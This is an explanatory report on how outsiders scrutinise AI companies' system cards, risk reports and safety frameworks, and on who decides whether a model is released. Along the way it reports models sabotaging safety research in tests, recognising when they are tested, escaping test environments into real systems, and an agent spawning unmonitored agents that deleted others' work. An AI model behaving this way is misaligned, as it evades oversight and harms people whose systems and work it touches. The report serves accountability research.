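# Outside criticism of AI companies' safety statements, and who should judge whether a model is released

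## What AI companies publish about safety, and who decides on a release

Frontier AI companies, such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, develop AI models at or near the highest level of capability. Most of these are large language models, the kind behind the chatbots Claude, ChatGPT and Gemini. Skills that make a model useful to a programmer or a biologist can also help someone break into a computer network or make a weapon, so these companies test new models for dangers before release and publish accounts of what they find. A safety statement is anything a company publishes about the dangers of its models or how it handles them, from a technical report to a chief executive's essay.

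The companies also decide whether to offer a model to everyone, to selected users only, or to nobody outside the company. Critics outside the industry dispute whether particular safety statements are true. Some of them also dispute whether the company that built a model should decide on its release.

### The documents

A safety framework is a company's standing policy on which dangers it tests for and what it will do if a model crosses a threshold. Anthropic published the first, the Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI policy research institute GovAI, counts eleven other companies that have since adopted something similar. OpenAI's version is called the Preparedness Framework, and Google DeepMind's is called the Frontier Safety Framework. Lawmakers in California, New York and the European Union have built on these policies. According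 to *AI Safety Frameworks* (2026), an article on The AI Downside, a website critical of the industry, such policies have four parts: thresholds of dangerous ability, tests for them, the safeguards required before release, and a promise to hold the model back if the safeguards fall short. Anthropic has since made its own promise depend partly on what competitors do. Staff work from the framework, and regulators and critics judge the company's conduct against it. Anthropic and OpenAI have each written a separate document for their legal duties, though OpenAI (2026) still calls the Preparedness Framework the foundation of its approach.

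A system card, which some companies call a model card or model report, is the report a company publishes with a model to describe its abilities, tests, risks and safeguards. It can run to more than 200 pages, and its readers are mostly researchers, journalists and customers' technical staff. Companies correct these cards after publication. Two days after the 9 June launch of Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic noted in the change log of their *System Card* (2026) that it had fixed several figures that carried the wrong model's name.

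A risk report presents a company's argument about how large the risks from all its models are, given its safeguards. Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company publishes one every three to six months and has to explain why it believes the benefits of its models justify the risks. Anthropic removes some passages from the public version, for reasons that include trade secrets and public safety. The board of directors, at least 200 employees and, in some cases, outside reviewers get the full text.

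Companies write announcements for customers, investors and the press. Anthropic's newest, *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), includes a paragraph on safeguards alongside claims about speed, a list of scientific achievements and the price. Executives also write essays and books, mainly for politicians and the general public, about what society should do about AI. In *The Coming Wave*, Mustafa Suleyman, the head of Microsoft AI, argues that export controls on advanced chips can give governments more time.

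### One model from tests to launch

On 1 September 2026 Anthropic released a model in two configurations, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1. Its *System Card* (2026) describes in unusual detail how an ordinary release proceeds.

Anthropic began testing the model during training, using snapshots taken at several points. It also tested a "helpful-only" version, which lacks the training that makes a model refuse dangerous requests, because refusals can hide some of what a model can do. The tests covered biological and chemical weapons, hacking, the automation of AI research, and alignment, meaning whether the model behaves as its makers and users intend. They also covered responses to users in a mental health crisis, political bias, and the model's own welfare. Anthropic ran most of the tests itself. Outside evaluators ran some, and Anthropic writes that their input contributes to its launch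 decisions.

Anthropic, for example, judges the results of biological tests against two thresholds in its framework. A model reaches CB-1 if it could significantly help people with basic technical training make a known chemical or biological weapon capable of catastrophic damage. It reaches CB-2 if it could replace the few world-leading specialists a well-funded team would need to develop a new weapon of this kind.

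For CB-1, Anthropic relied largely on automated tests. The model scored 0.81 and 0.87 on two long virology tasks, and Anthropic considers any score above 0.80 notable. On virology questions with images, it scored 0.58, while human experts averaged 0.221. It did worse at designing DNA fragments that get past the screening of companies that make DNA to order. It met all five criteria for only one of ten pathogens, though Anthropic doubts that this test measures much about the real world. The company concluded that the model may have crossed CB-1 and treated it as if it had.

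The CB-2 assessment depended more on people. Experts in biological and chemical defence tried to develop catastrophic scenarios with the model's help and rated that help from 0 (nothing beyond a textbook or a web search) to 4 (comparable to a world-leading expert). The biologists' median was 2. Two of the chemists found the model comparable to a knowledgeable specialist, while a third gave it 0. In another exercise, five biologists with doctorates, each paired with a specialist in language models, had 16 hours to work out how to protect a crop against an engineered disease. The graders could not reliably tell the plans of plant disease specialists from those of general microbiologists, which suggests that the model had closed much of the gap in expertise. Anthropic nevertheless decided that the model falls short of CB-2, though no single score settled the question. It cited weak original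 ideas, poor strategic judgment and mistakes that only an expert would catch, and said it holds this view "with some uncertainty".

The card also includes unfavourable findings. The model gave undesirable answers to single harmful requests somewhat more often than its recent predecessors did, and an outside tester saw it exploit a flaw in its test environment to read files outside that environment. Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned behaviour from "very low" to "low", mainly because of incidents with earlier models.

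For a model at CB-1, Anthropic's framework calls for classifiers (programs that screen requests and answers), exemptions for trusted users, rewards for people who report ways around the safeguards, and protection against theft of the model's weights (the learned numbers that make it up). Anthropic also restricted some advanced biology research, which its verdict on CB-2 did not require.

At Anthropic, the Responsible Scaling Officer, an employee in charge of carrying out the framework, approves deployment decisions based on the risk assessments. When a risk report is due, this officer and the chief executive make the final decision on whether the assessment is adequate and on the plans that follow from it. They then inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that appoints some of the directors. The board and the trust have to approve the report themselves only if the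 case for going ahead relies heavily on marginal risk, the argument that the company's models add little to a danger that competitors' models create anyway.

At OpenAI, an internal Safety Advisory Group reads one report on a model's abilities and another on its safeguards. When OpenAI last revised its *Preparedness Framework*, it explained that the group advises the leadership on whether the model is safe enough to deploy. Under the framework, the leadership can accept or reject that advice, and a committee of the board oversees the decision. OpenAI (2025) told the organisers of an international AI summit in Paris that this committee can delay a release until safety concerns are resolved. Neither company gives outside evaluators a vote.

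A company may approve a release that is limited to certain users. Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 have identical weights. Anyone can use Fable 5.1, which has safeguards that block certain work in biology and cybersecurity. Mythos 5.1 has looser safeguards and is open only to individuals and organisations that Anthropic has vetted, though business customers can also use it indirectly, through a product that scans their code for security flaws. OpenAI released its GPT-6 Astra in stages that same month, first to a limited group of organisations and then, over the following days, to paying users. A company may also keep a model to itself or share it with a few partners, as Anthropic did in the spring of 2026 with a model it considered too dangerous for general use. At the other extreme, it can publish the weights, as the Chinese company DeepSeek did in January 2025, after which nobody can withdraw the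 model.

### The basic difficulty

The company judges its own product at every step of such a release. It holds most of the evidence, decides what the evidence means, and writes the public account of the process. It also earns money if it approves the release. According to Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026), Fable 5.1 went on sale at $10 per million tokens (fragments of words) that a customer sends to the model and $50 per million that the model returns.

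Safety thresholds leave wide room for interpretation. When Anthropic had to decide in February 2026 whether its model Claude Opus 4.6 had crossed a threshold for automating AI research, it wrote that ruling this out required assessments "more subjective than we would like" (Anthropic, 2026).

Outsiders are badly placed to check AI companies' safety statements. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) point out in *Frontier AI Auditing* that most outsiders work from public information and public products. Such material rarely shows the conditions under which a company ran a test, or whether it softened or withheld a bad result. When a company gives outsiders more access, it usually does so under a private contract, and it can influence the timing, scope and publication of what they find. Brundage and his co-authors do not think more disclosure alone would solve the problem, since companies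 have good reasons to keep many details confidential. They want auditors with access to those details, because they see no reason to trust companies "checking their own homework" when other industries have a poor record of it.

The law still leaves release decisions largely to the companies. When Anthropic held back its model in the spring of 2026, no regulator could have required it to, and no government could have stopped a general release, according to *The Governance Gap Mythos Exposed*, an article in Just Security, an online journal of law and security policy. The European Union could not enforce its rules for such models until that August, and the state laws in California and New York require disclosure but do not let regulators halt a release.

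### The critics and their two complaints

Outside critics can work from the published documents alone. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, reviewed Anthropic's system card for the successor models, Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, two days after their launch in November 2026. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, Mowshowitz (2026) agreed that the model had not reached CB-2 but wanted to know what score would have counted as reaching it. He rejected Anthropic's finding that the model also fell short of the threshold for automated research, which Anthropic sets at a doubling of the pace of AI progress. He cited a new outside estimate that AI was already speeding up research inside the company about 1.9 times, and possibly as much as three times. He thinks such judgments come down to "vibes", but that most of the resulting decisions are good. Ten days later, in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, Mowshowitz (2026)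 wrote about a card that OpenAI had published that same week.

The estimate he cited came from METR, a non-profit that measures what AI models can do on their own. METR is an outside evaluator, meaning it tests a company's models or checks its claims without being part of the company. It had also tested Mythos 5.1 before launch. OpenAI used the British government's AI Security Institute and the evaluator Apollo Research in the same way, and its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) has separate sections on their work.

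Academics such as Yoshua Bengio of the Université de Montréal, a co-author of *Frontier AI Auditing*, also write about how companies test their models and how outsiders could check the results. Another co-author, Steven Adler, used to work on safety at OpenAI and has seen from the inside how a company prepares a release. The Future of Life Institute, a campaign group, grades the companies, and none got better than a C+ in its 2025 index. Journalists compare what a company says now with what it said before. For example, the reporter of Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) observed that Anthropic released a public version of such a model less than three months after taking the view that no existing safeguards were sufficient for one.

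That observation can support either of two opposite complaints. One is safety-washing, which means presenting a company or product as safer than its conduct or evidence supports. On this view, the danger in the spring was real, and Anthropic released the model before its safeguards were good enough. The other is hype, which means presenting a model as more capable or more dangerous than the evidence supports. Critics who suspect hype would say the warning exaggerated the danger and made the product look powerful. Anthropic's explanation is that its safeguards had improved in the meantime.

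A single document can invite both complaints, because it usually makes separate claims about what a model can do and how safely it will behave. Anthropic's announcement of Fable 5 and Mythos 5 reported that Mythos 5, with little human guidance, had trained a scientific model that outperformed one recently published in the journal *Science*. The same announcement described the level of misaligned behaviour as low. OpenAI made a similar pair of claims in September 2026. Its *Path to Astra* said that Astra can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. Two days later OpenAI published the system card, and its launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, called the model the world's "most intelligent and aligned". To support "aligned", the announcement cited a test in which Astra never went beyond its authorised target, whereas an earlier model without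 its usual safeguards had done so 48% of the time.

Both claims in such a pair make the product look good, and a company could exaggerate both at once. An outsider who suspects hype needs to test what the model can do, which is often possible with the public version. Safety-washing is harder to check, because the company holds most of the evidence about how well its safeguards work and what it knew when it approved the release.

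## Whether a company's evidence supports its claim that a model is safe

A test score describes how a model did on a set of tasks. A safety claim is the further conclusion that the model is safe enough to release or that its safeguards are adequate. *NeurIPS Should Require Reproducibility Standards for Frontier AI Safety Claims* (2026), a paper addressed to a leading machine-learning conference, defines the difference between the two this way. A company needs an argument to get from the score to the claim, and a critic can check much of that argument from the published text alone.

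### The parts of a safety claim

Developers in industries such as aviation and energy have long had to argue that a system is safe before it goes into use. This argument is called a safety case. According to *After Mythos*, a brief by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), it consists of an assertion about the system's safety, the evidence for it, and the remaining assumptions and uncertainties. AI companies also measure their models against thresholds and have to explain how the results relate to those thresholds. A safety claim about a frontier model therefore has five parts: the assertion, the test results, the threshold, the reasoning from results to conclusion, and the remaining uncertainty. *How Frontier AI Labs Present Safety Claims* (Samadi, 2026) rates eight release documents from four companies, with higher ratings where an outsider could follow the steps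 between these parts.

All five appear in the discussion of novel biological weapons in Anthropic's June 2026 system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic asserted that Mythos 5 does not reach CB-2, the threshold for replacing world-leading specialists. Its strongest result was evidence against that claim. In the crop-protection exercise, which Anthropic later repeated with Mythos 5.1, two of the three teams without a plant disease expert beat all three teams that had one. The graders estimated that these 16 hours of work would have taken 40 to 95 working days without AI. Anthropic countered that Mythos 5 had the same weaknesses in original ideas and strategic judgment that it later cited for Mythos 5.1. It also discounted good test results in general, because in its experience models do worse in real work than on well-defined tasks. It acknowledged uncertainty as well, placing the model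 near the threshold and saying that it had no way to test whether the model's biological designs would work.

A critic can start by checking whether the company's claim stays the same throughout the document. In the executive summary of that card, Anthropic rated the risk from misaligned behaviour as "low". Thirteen pages later it called the risk "very low". The slip matters a little, because in August Anthropic announced that its estimate had risen from "very low" to "low".

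To judge the test results, the critic needs to know which version of the model the company tested, which safeguards it had, how people do on the same tasks, and how hard the testers tried to bring out the model's abilities, which specialists call elicitation. According to a footnote in the June card, the experts who probed the model for weapons knowledge used an earlier version without the usual refusals. Anthropic expected the final model to have similar abilities but did not compare the two directly.

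Readers can check a company's claim that a model is below a threshold by looking for a result that would have put the model over it. One of Anthropic's tests asked the model to predict whether altered virus shells of a kind used in gene therapy would assemble properly. Anthropic set the bar for notable ability at beating a standard protein-prediction program by reasoning alone. Every Claude model it tested from Sonnet 4.6 onward has cleared that bar, but Anthropic has placed none of them over the CB-2 threshold. Clearing the bar therefore doesn't by itself put a model over the threshold, and Anthropic doesn't specify in its conclusions any combination of results that would.

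The reasoning may have gaps even where each result is sound. For example, a model that recognises a test may behave better in it than in real use. When testers from Britain's AI Security Institute asked Mythos 5 to tell real usage data from artificial copies of it, the model was right 84% of the time. Readers also cannot always check the evidence. Anthropic's case in the card that AI has not doubled the pace of its research rests partly on internal measurements that it does not publish.

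### What a clean test leaves open

Uncertainty is the part of the evidence that companies could most easily quantify. Suppose a tester sends a model 300 dangerous requests and it refuses them all. If the model fails with probability *p* on each request, and the trials are independent, the chance of *n* refusals in a row is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. For a failure rate of 1% and 300 trials, this is 0.049, so a model with that failure rate would still pass the test about one time in twenty.

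Statisticians usually work at 95% confidence, which here means finding the failure rate at which there would be only a 5% chance of seeing no failures in *n* tests. That rate is very close to 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. This approximation is called the "rule of three". *Confidence intervals for maximum unseen probabilities, with application to sequential sampling design* (2026) credits the classic discussion to Hanley and Lippman-Hand (1983) and notes that the same problem arises in clinical trials, where claims of safety often rest on the absence of observed side effects.

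Even a low failure rate can produce many failures if a model is used often. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) multiplies the failure rate by the number of uses, so a 1% rate would lead to 10,000 failures in a million uses. The table applies this calculation to other tests that found no failures, with trial counts from *R-BED* (2026), a framework for evaluating AI systems, and *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026).

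| Trials without a failure | Highest failure rate not ruled out (95% confidence) | Failures in a million uses at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 29 | 10% | 100,000 |
| 300 | 1% | 10,000 |
| 520 | 0.57% | 5,700 |
| 2,100 | 0.14% | 1,400 |
| 2,995 | 0.1% | 1,000 |

When a model passes a safety test with no failures, the result only sets an upper limit on its failure rate, and the true rate could be zero. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* covers eight public sets of harmful requests. Seven are large enough for a clean result to rule out a failure rate of 1%, but none can rule out 0.1%, since the largest has 2,100 requests. A model with a 0.1% failure rate would have a 73% chance of passing StrongREJECT, a set of 313 requests, without a failure. A company that reports a clean result could also report the upper limit, because it already has the numbers needed to calculate it.

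The calculation assumes that the trials resemble real use. If the tester sent only dangerous requests, the million uses must also be dangerous requests, but most of what people ask a chatbot is harmless. An attacker, however, does not choose requests at random and can keep reusing a wording that works, so the failure rate under attack may be well above the ceiling. The count also depends on what the tester calls a failure. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* uses a strict definition that covers only harmful answers, a wider one that adds any failure to refuse, and a third that adds gibberish.

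### What the 2025 reports left out

In 2025 critics reviewed reports from OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic and argued that most of them did not support their conclusions. Their main complaint was that the companies did not explain their reasoning. OpenAI wrote that its models were "on the cusp" of being able to help novices make known biological weapons. Its o3 model equalled or clearly beat human experts on three of four biology tests, and scored so high on the fourth that OpenAI considered the test nearly saturated. These scores do little to rule out a dangerous ability, and OpenAI did not explain why it thought o3 lacked one. Anthropic published thresholds for many of its tests of Claude Sonnet 4 but mostly did not explain what the thresholds meant or which mattered.

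The critics also suspected that the companies were underestimating their models through weak elicitation. On one group of AI research tasks, Anthropic reported a score of 0.21 for Claude Sonnet 3.6, whereas METR had earlier measured 0.51 for the same model. Other researchers repeated some of Meta's hacking tests with better methods, and on one set the score rose from 5% to 100%. When Google DeepMind recalculated its own result on a research test to allow the model several attempts, the score rose from about 0.15 to about 0.72. These cases show that a low score may reflect the tester's effort more than the model's ability. The critics picked them because the evidence was public, so the cases cannot establish how common the problem was.

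To allow more systematic checks, McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) drew up a common standard in *STREAM (ChemBio)* after consulting 23 experts from government, universities, civil society and AI companies. The standard has 28 criteria for reporting tests of chemical and biological knowledge. Among other things, a company should give the number of questions, an example question, the exact version of the model, the score of human experts, and the evidence that would have led it to a different conclusion. Because STREAM measures only how well a company reports a test, a badly designed test can still get full marks if the company describes it thoroughly.

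Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025), in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, applied the STREAM standard to three reports from that spring, on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Two of the researchers scored most of the tests independently, all three then resolved the differences, and they sent the results to the companies for comment before finishing. All three had helped write STREAM, which did not exist when the companies wrote their reports.

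On any one test, each company met at most about half of the applicable criteria, even counting those it met only in part. OpenAI did best, with 11 of 20 on a test about laboratory protocols, but it met only 8 of 22 on another. Anthropic's best result was 11 of 23, and Google DeepMind's was 5 of 19. The companies had different gaps, though. Together they met 16 of 23 criteria at least in part, which suggests that each could improve a good deal by copying the others. None gave enough information on the other seven, which included example questions, full details of elicitation, and the conditions under which the company would have changed its conclusion.

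Some of the omissions changed how a reader would interpret the results. Google DeepMind compared Gemini 2.5 Pro only with its own earlier models. When Reed and colleagues added human experts' scores to the comparison, the model scored higher than the experts on three of six tests and about the same on the others, though the experts had taken a harder version of one test. OpenAI reported that o3 and its predecessor o1 both scored 59% on a virology test with one correct answer per question, which looks like no progress. The test's makers later ran both models on a harder format that asks for every correct answer, and o3 scored 44% against 35% for o1. Anthropic reported results on 33 private questions about biological weapons without showing any of them, so a reader could not tell whether they tested recall of facts or planning.

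Three reports on one kind of danger are a small sample, and they are now a year and a half old. Reed and colleagues had the impression that reporting was becoming more detailed. It has certainly become longer, from about 120 pages in the Claude 4 card to more than 300 in the card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5.

### The Fable 5 and Mythos 5 card

*CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5* summarises a 2026 study by Simula, a Norwegian research institute. The researchers compared this system card with four earlier Anthropic cards and with cards from OpenAI and Google to assess how open the companies were and how much of their published accounts an outsider could verify. They did not test the models.

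The researchers found that outsiders cannot reproduce several of the strongest results in the card. Some depend on Anthropic's internal test software or on very large amounts of computing power, and others on settings that the public version of the model does not offer. The researchers found much the same at OpenAI and Google. They credited Anthropic with telling readers more than its competitors about how its models compare with others and about contamination, which occurs when a model has seen the test questions in training. But they noted that Anthropic had stopped disclosing some details about contamination.

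Their most serious charge was that Anthropic had reported declines in safety quietly, under a reassuring headline. They said the model had become more prone to sabotaging AI safety research, more vulnerable to malicious instructions hidden in material it reads (prompt injection), and worse at handling conversations about self-harm. They saw similar declines in OpenAI's documentation for GPT-5.5.

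Anyone can check this charge against the card, and it is partly right. Simula wrote that Mythos 5 was about seven times more likely than older versions to compromise safety research. The figure comes from tests in which the AI Security Institute gave the models transcripts where the sabotage had already begun and let them continue. Mythos 5 continued it 14% of the time, compared with 2% for Mythos Preview and 1% for two Opus models. When the sabotage had not already begun, Mythos 5 never sabotaged the research. Simula's summary doesn't mention that the figure applies only to sabotage already under way. The institute considered the increase noteworthy but warned that a model may never meet such a situation in real use.

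The complaint about the headline is fairer. In its launch announcement, Anthropic said the model's level of misaligned behaviour was similar to that of Opus 4.8, which had continued the sabotage far less often. Neither the announcement nor the card's executive summary mentions the sabotage result. The summary does report the decline on self-harm, so Anthropic did not leave out all of the bad news. Anthropic cites the best score yet on an outside benchmark for prompt injection, and Simula's finding presumably rests on other tests in the card.

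Simula also objected to a safeguard that made the model perform worse on certain advanced tasks without telling the user. This was apparently the original version of a measure against people who use Claude to build competing models. Two days after the launch, Anthropic changed the measure to send such requests to an older model. Anthropic's own apps now notify the user when this happens.

### A critic who changed his mind

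Close reading can also improve a critic's opinion of a company. Mowshowitz had been sceptical about Anthropic's periodic risk reports, but he wrote "It turns out I was wrong" in *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) after reading all 186 pages of the August 2026 edition.

Mowshowitz was impressed that Anthropic had disclosed failures it didn't have to disclose. In training several models, it had accidentally let the process that rewards good answers take the model's private reasoning into account. For Mythos Preview, this affected 5.1% of the training episodes. A model trained this way may learn to write reasoning that looks good, which makes the reasoning less useful for catching bad behaviour. Because of a bug, Anthropic had also trained an early stage of Fable 5 and Mythos 5 to misbehave, when it had only meant to train the model to admit misbehaviour. It restarted the training from an earlier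 point. An employee's AI agent had also started other agents that nobody was monitoring, on computers with access to very sensitive resources, and one of these agents deleted other people's work. Mowshowitz had expected mistakes at least this bad, but he hadn't expected to read about them all.

Mowshowitz was much less impressed by the argument that the risk is low. Anthropic's case relies on a list of eight ways in which a misaligned model could contribute to a catastrophe. He objects that preparing for eight dangers a company has chosen shows little about the ones it did not think of. He also criticises Anthropic's monitoring of internal use, where a second round of filtering cuts false alarms by a factor of about 185 but also discards most of the real alarms in two categories. Since he assumed that Anthropic had put forward its best arguments, their weakness made him slightly less confident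 that the risk is low. He would lean towards "medium", although he doubts that anyone has a strict definition of these words. METR reached a similar view of part of the February report in its *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report*.

Mowshowitz therefore thought better of Anthropic's openness but worse of its safety case. His opinion of its openness depends on Anthropic not leaving out the worst, which he acknowledges he could not check. Anthropic had described the failures as a representative sample and had redacted parts of the report.

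### Whether outsiders should concentrate on these documents

Some critics argue that reading system cards and risk reports closely is among the most useful things outsiders can do. They expect these documents to get worse as models become more dangerous, because companies will have more secrets to protect and stronger reasons to play down the risks when addressing governments, the public and their own staff. Outsiders will also have less time to read a card before harm could occur. Careful readers might counteract this by giving companies a reason to put more work into their evidence. Employees may also sincerely believe a weak argument until an outsider points out the flaw. Proof that a company had badly underestimated a risk might move a government to act.

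A reader doesn't need special access to judge whether a company's evidence supports its safety claim. They can check whether each conclusion follows from what comes before it, look for other explanations of the results, and ask the people who designed a test how they interpret the scores.

The objection to judging safety reports harshly is that the criticism falls on the companies that disclose the most. Reed and colleagues chose their three reports because they were among the most detailed available. Some other companies avoided a poor assessment because they had published no report on their leading model, or one too thin to compare. Anthropic disclosed a failure in its August report, which led to headlines such as The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. If companies get bad press only when they disclose information, they will learn to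 disclose less.

Those who favour close reading answer that critics should put the same question to competitors that have disclosed nothing, and treat non-disclosure as a worse sign than an admitted problem. Simula partly did this by pointing out where Anthropic told readers more than its rivals and where OpenAI had similar problems. The objection is a good reason to criticise companies fairly, but it does not make a weak argument stronger. A critic who spares a company because it is open misleads readers about the evidence.

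### What reading cannot detect

A reader can find a gap in a company's argument but cannot detect an omitted fact if the text gives no sign of it. In May 2025, Anthropic first released models with classifiers designed to block help with biological weapons. The Next Web reported that these classifiers did not run on contractors' traffic from then until April 2026. According to Mowshowitz, this involved roughly 50,000 people and 133 million exchanges. During those eleven months, anyone could assess Anthropic's published case for the classifiers, but they could not have learned from it that the classifiers were off for these contractors.

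Sometimes the company, like its outside critics, does not know what its models have done. In the summer of 2026, Anthropic reviewed its past cybersecurity tests and discovered that its models had broken into real systems outside the test environment. Anthropic later wrote that its earlier system cards had described milder forms of the same behaviour. A careful reader of those cards might have been less surprised by the break-ins, but could not have known about them.

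Even after such a disclosure, readers may not have enough information to interpret it. The office of Rep. Casar, a member of the US Congress, listed questions that Anthropic had not fully answered, including which models and what period its review of 141,006 test runs covered, and whether the three incidents it had reported by then were the only ones. Mowshowitz had taken 141,006 to be the number of times a model had unintended internet access, but in the letter it is the number of runs Anthropic reviewed.

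Deliberate concealment is even harder to spot from outside. McCaslin and colleagues note that the drug company Merck obscured worrying data about its painkiller Vioxx for five years before the drug left the market. They accept that an AI company has to keep some details of its tests secret because these could help someone build a weapon. They want the company to show those details to an independent body, such as a government AI institute, and to include that body's statement in its report.

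## Safety promises and how they change

A claim about a model is true or false when the company makes it. For example, Anthropic was either right or wrong when it wrote that Mythos 5 fell short of CB-2. A promise concerns what the company will do later, and it can fail in more ways. It may be too vague for anyone to tell whether the company kept it, or the company may break it or rewrite it to allow conduct that would once have broken it.

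Companies make most of these promises in their safety frameworks, which now have some legal force. California law lets the state fine a company up to $1 million for violating its own framework, though Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks*, note that nobody yet knows what would count as a violation. The same law lets a company change its framework if it publishes the new version with a justification within thirty days, so a critic who reads only the current version cannot tell what the company used to promise.

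### How much of a revision companies disclose

In *Silent Revision* (2026), Louis Yiven Zhu of the Oxford Internet Institute set out to measure how much readers could learn from AI companies about changes to their safety frameworks. Zhu collected the frameworks of the twelve developers that have published one. Seven of these developers had released at least two numbered or dated versions. Zhu traced 710 commitments across twelve pairs of consecutive versions. For eight pairs, the company had published some account of the revision, such as a changelog or an announcement. The other four pairs belong to Elon Musk's xAI, which published none.

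Zhu first split the older version into commitments, meaning statements in which the company binds itself to a practice, however weakly, so "may" counts as well as "must". Zhu then looked for the matching passage in the newer version and recorded whether the company had kept, strengthened, weakened, removed or relocated the commitment. A relocated commitment survives only in another document or as a non-binding recommendation. If a commitment became stronger in one respect and weaker in another, Zhu counted it as weakened. Zhu also searched the newer version for commitments that were not in the older one.

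Zhu then set aside mere rewording, calling a change material if it altered at least one of six things: what the commitment covers, what triggers it, who has to act, how strongly it binds, what the company discloses, or what follows from a test result.

Zhu then asked what someone would learn about each material change from the company's account alone. A change counts as announced (*A*) if the reader would learn that this commitment had changed and in which direction. It counts as partially announced (*P*) if the account points to the commitment, or to its type, without giving the direction or substance. It counts as silent (*S*) if the account does not identify it at all. With *M* = *A* + *P* + *S* material changes in total, the "silent revision rate" has two forms:

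- strict rate = (*S* + *P*) / *M*
- lenient rate = *S* / *M*

Suppose a company revises a framework of eight commitments. It leaves four alone, changes four and adds one, which makes five material changes.

| Old version | New version | Company's changelog | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test models every three months | Test models every six months | "Adjusted the testing schedule" | Weakened, partially announced |
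| Outside experts will test each model | Outside experts may test each model | Nothing | Weakened, silent |
| Delay the release if a safeguard fails | Delay it unless the chief executive approves | "The chief executive can now approve a release despite a failed safeguard" | Weakened, announced |
| Publish results within 60 days | Publish results within 30 days | "Results will now appear within 30 days" | Strengthened, announced |
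| None | Train staff to report safety concerns | Nothing | Added, silent |

The strict rate is (2 + 1) / 5, or 60%, and the lenient rate is 2 / 5, or 40%. Leaving out the addition, three of the four changes, or 75%, weaken existing commitments.

In the eight real revisions with an account, the companies made 392 material changes. The strict rate was 64% (95% confidence interval 59% to 69%) and the lenient rate was 30%. Only the strict rate includes changes that a company mentioned just in general terms. For example, Microsoft changed its promise to discuss improvements to its framework from every six months to at least every twelve, and its changelog described this as "adjusting the update cadence".

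Across all twelve pairs, 75% of the changes to existing commitments weakened, removed or relocated them. Under the strict standard, companies failed to announce 70% of these weakenings, compared with 52% of the strengthenings. OpenAI had promised to continue giving outside researchers and governments access to its models for testing. The next version made this optional, and OpenAI did not mention the change in its twelve-item changelog. Google DeepMind had defined one threshold as AI progress speeding up substantially, "e.g. 2x", from the rates of 2020 to 2024. It replaced the figure and the dates with "historical rates" and announced that it had "sharpened" its definitions.

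### How far to trust these figures

The 75% figure leaves out 173 new commitments, so it makes the frameworks look as if they are shrinking. If new commitments count as improvements, the companies made 249 improvements and weakened 230 commitments. But this tally gives every commitment equal weight, and a new promise to train staff hardly makes up for a lost promise to delay a dangerous model.

The gap between weakenings and strengthenings almost disappears under the lenient standard, at 33% against 30%. Companies were therefore about equally likely to omit either kind of change entirely, but they described weakenings more vaguely. The gap appears in seven of the eight revisions, though half of the eight contain four strengthenings or fewer. Zhu does not infer that companies meant to deceive, since changelog writers may be most interested in what they have added.

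Claude models did much of the document coding under Zhu's direction, and Claude is made by Anthropic, one of the companies under study. Zhu individually reviewed 244 of the 710 entries from the first round, accepted the others after a spot check, and later re-examined 249 entries on which repeat runs had disagreed. No other person coded the documents independently, and Zhu had written the coding rules. These checks cut the lenient rate from 53% to 30%, because many changes were reclassified from silent to partially announced, but the strict rate fell only from 67% to 64%. On a sample of fifty entries, two other Claude models often disagreed with Zhu about whether an announcement was full or partial, but their strict rates were 52% and 55%, close to Zhu's 58%. The strict rate is therefore safer to quote than the lenient rate.

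The strict rate still depends on how finely one divides the text. It fell to 49% when Zhu counted sections of a framework instead of single commitments. No similar figure exists for other industries, so nobody can say whether 64% is unusually high.

Companies could make their revisions much easier to check by publishing redlines, marked-up copies that show every edit. Anthropic has done this for five of its revisions, which Zhu left out of the totals because nothing in them is hidden. Zhu traced one of the five and found that the redline marked all five material changes, but Anthropic did not announce two of them in its two written summaries. Zhu wants the law to require a list of every material change and its direction. At present, a general description can satisfy both the California law and the European Union's code of practice.

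### Scores for promises and for keeping them

Most outside assessments score a framework at one moment. Stelling and colleagues, working at the non-profit SaferAI, scored the same twelve companies against 65 weighted criteria drawn from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest at 34%, the Canadian company Cohere scored lowest at 8%, and the median was 18%. A company that matched the best of its peers on every criterion would have scored 51%, so companies could make up much of the shortfall with methods already in use. Every company scored below 25% on stating how much risk it would accept, and without such a statement outsiders have little chance of noticing when a company starts to accept more.

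Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, examined whether 16 companies had kept the eight commitments they made to the US government in 2023 and 2024. They turned the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators and looked for evidence in what each company had published by the end of 2024. The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored 83%, and Apple, which did not sign until July 2024, scored 13%. The average for protecting model weights from theft was 17%, and eleven companies scored zero.

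A zero in this study means the researchers found no adequate public evidence, but the company may still have kept its word. Only one of the eight commitments was to report publicly. Companies have good reasons to keep security measures secret, and some signatories mostly do not develop their own models. The wording of the commitments also made scoring difficult. For instance, signatories promised to "empower" their trust and safety teams without saying what that would involve.

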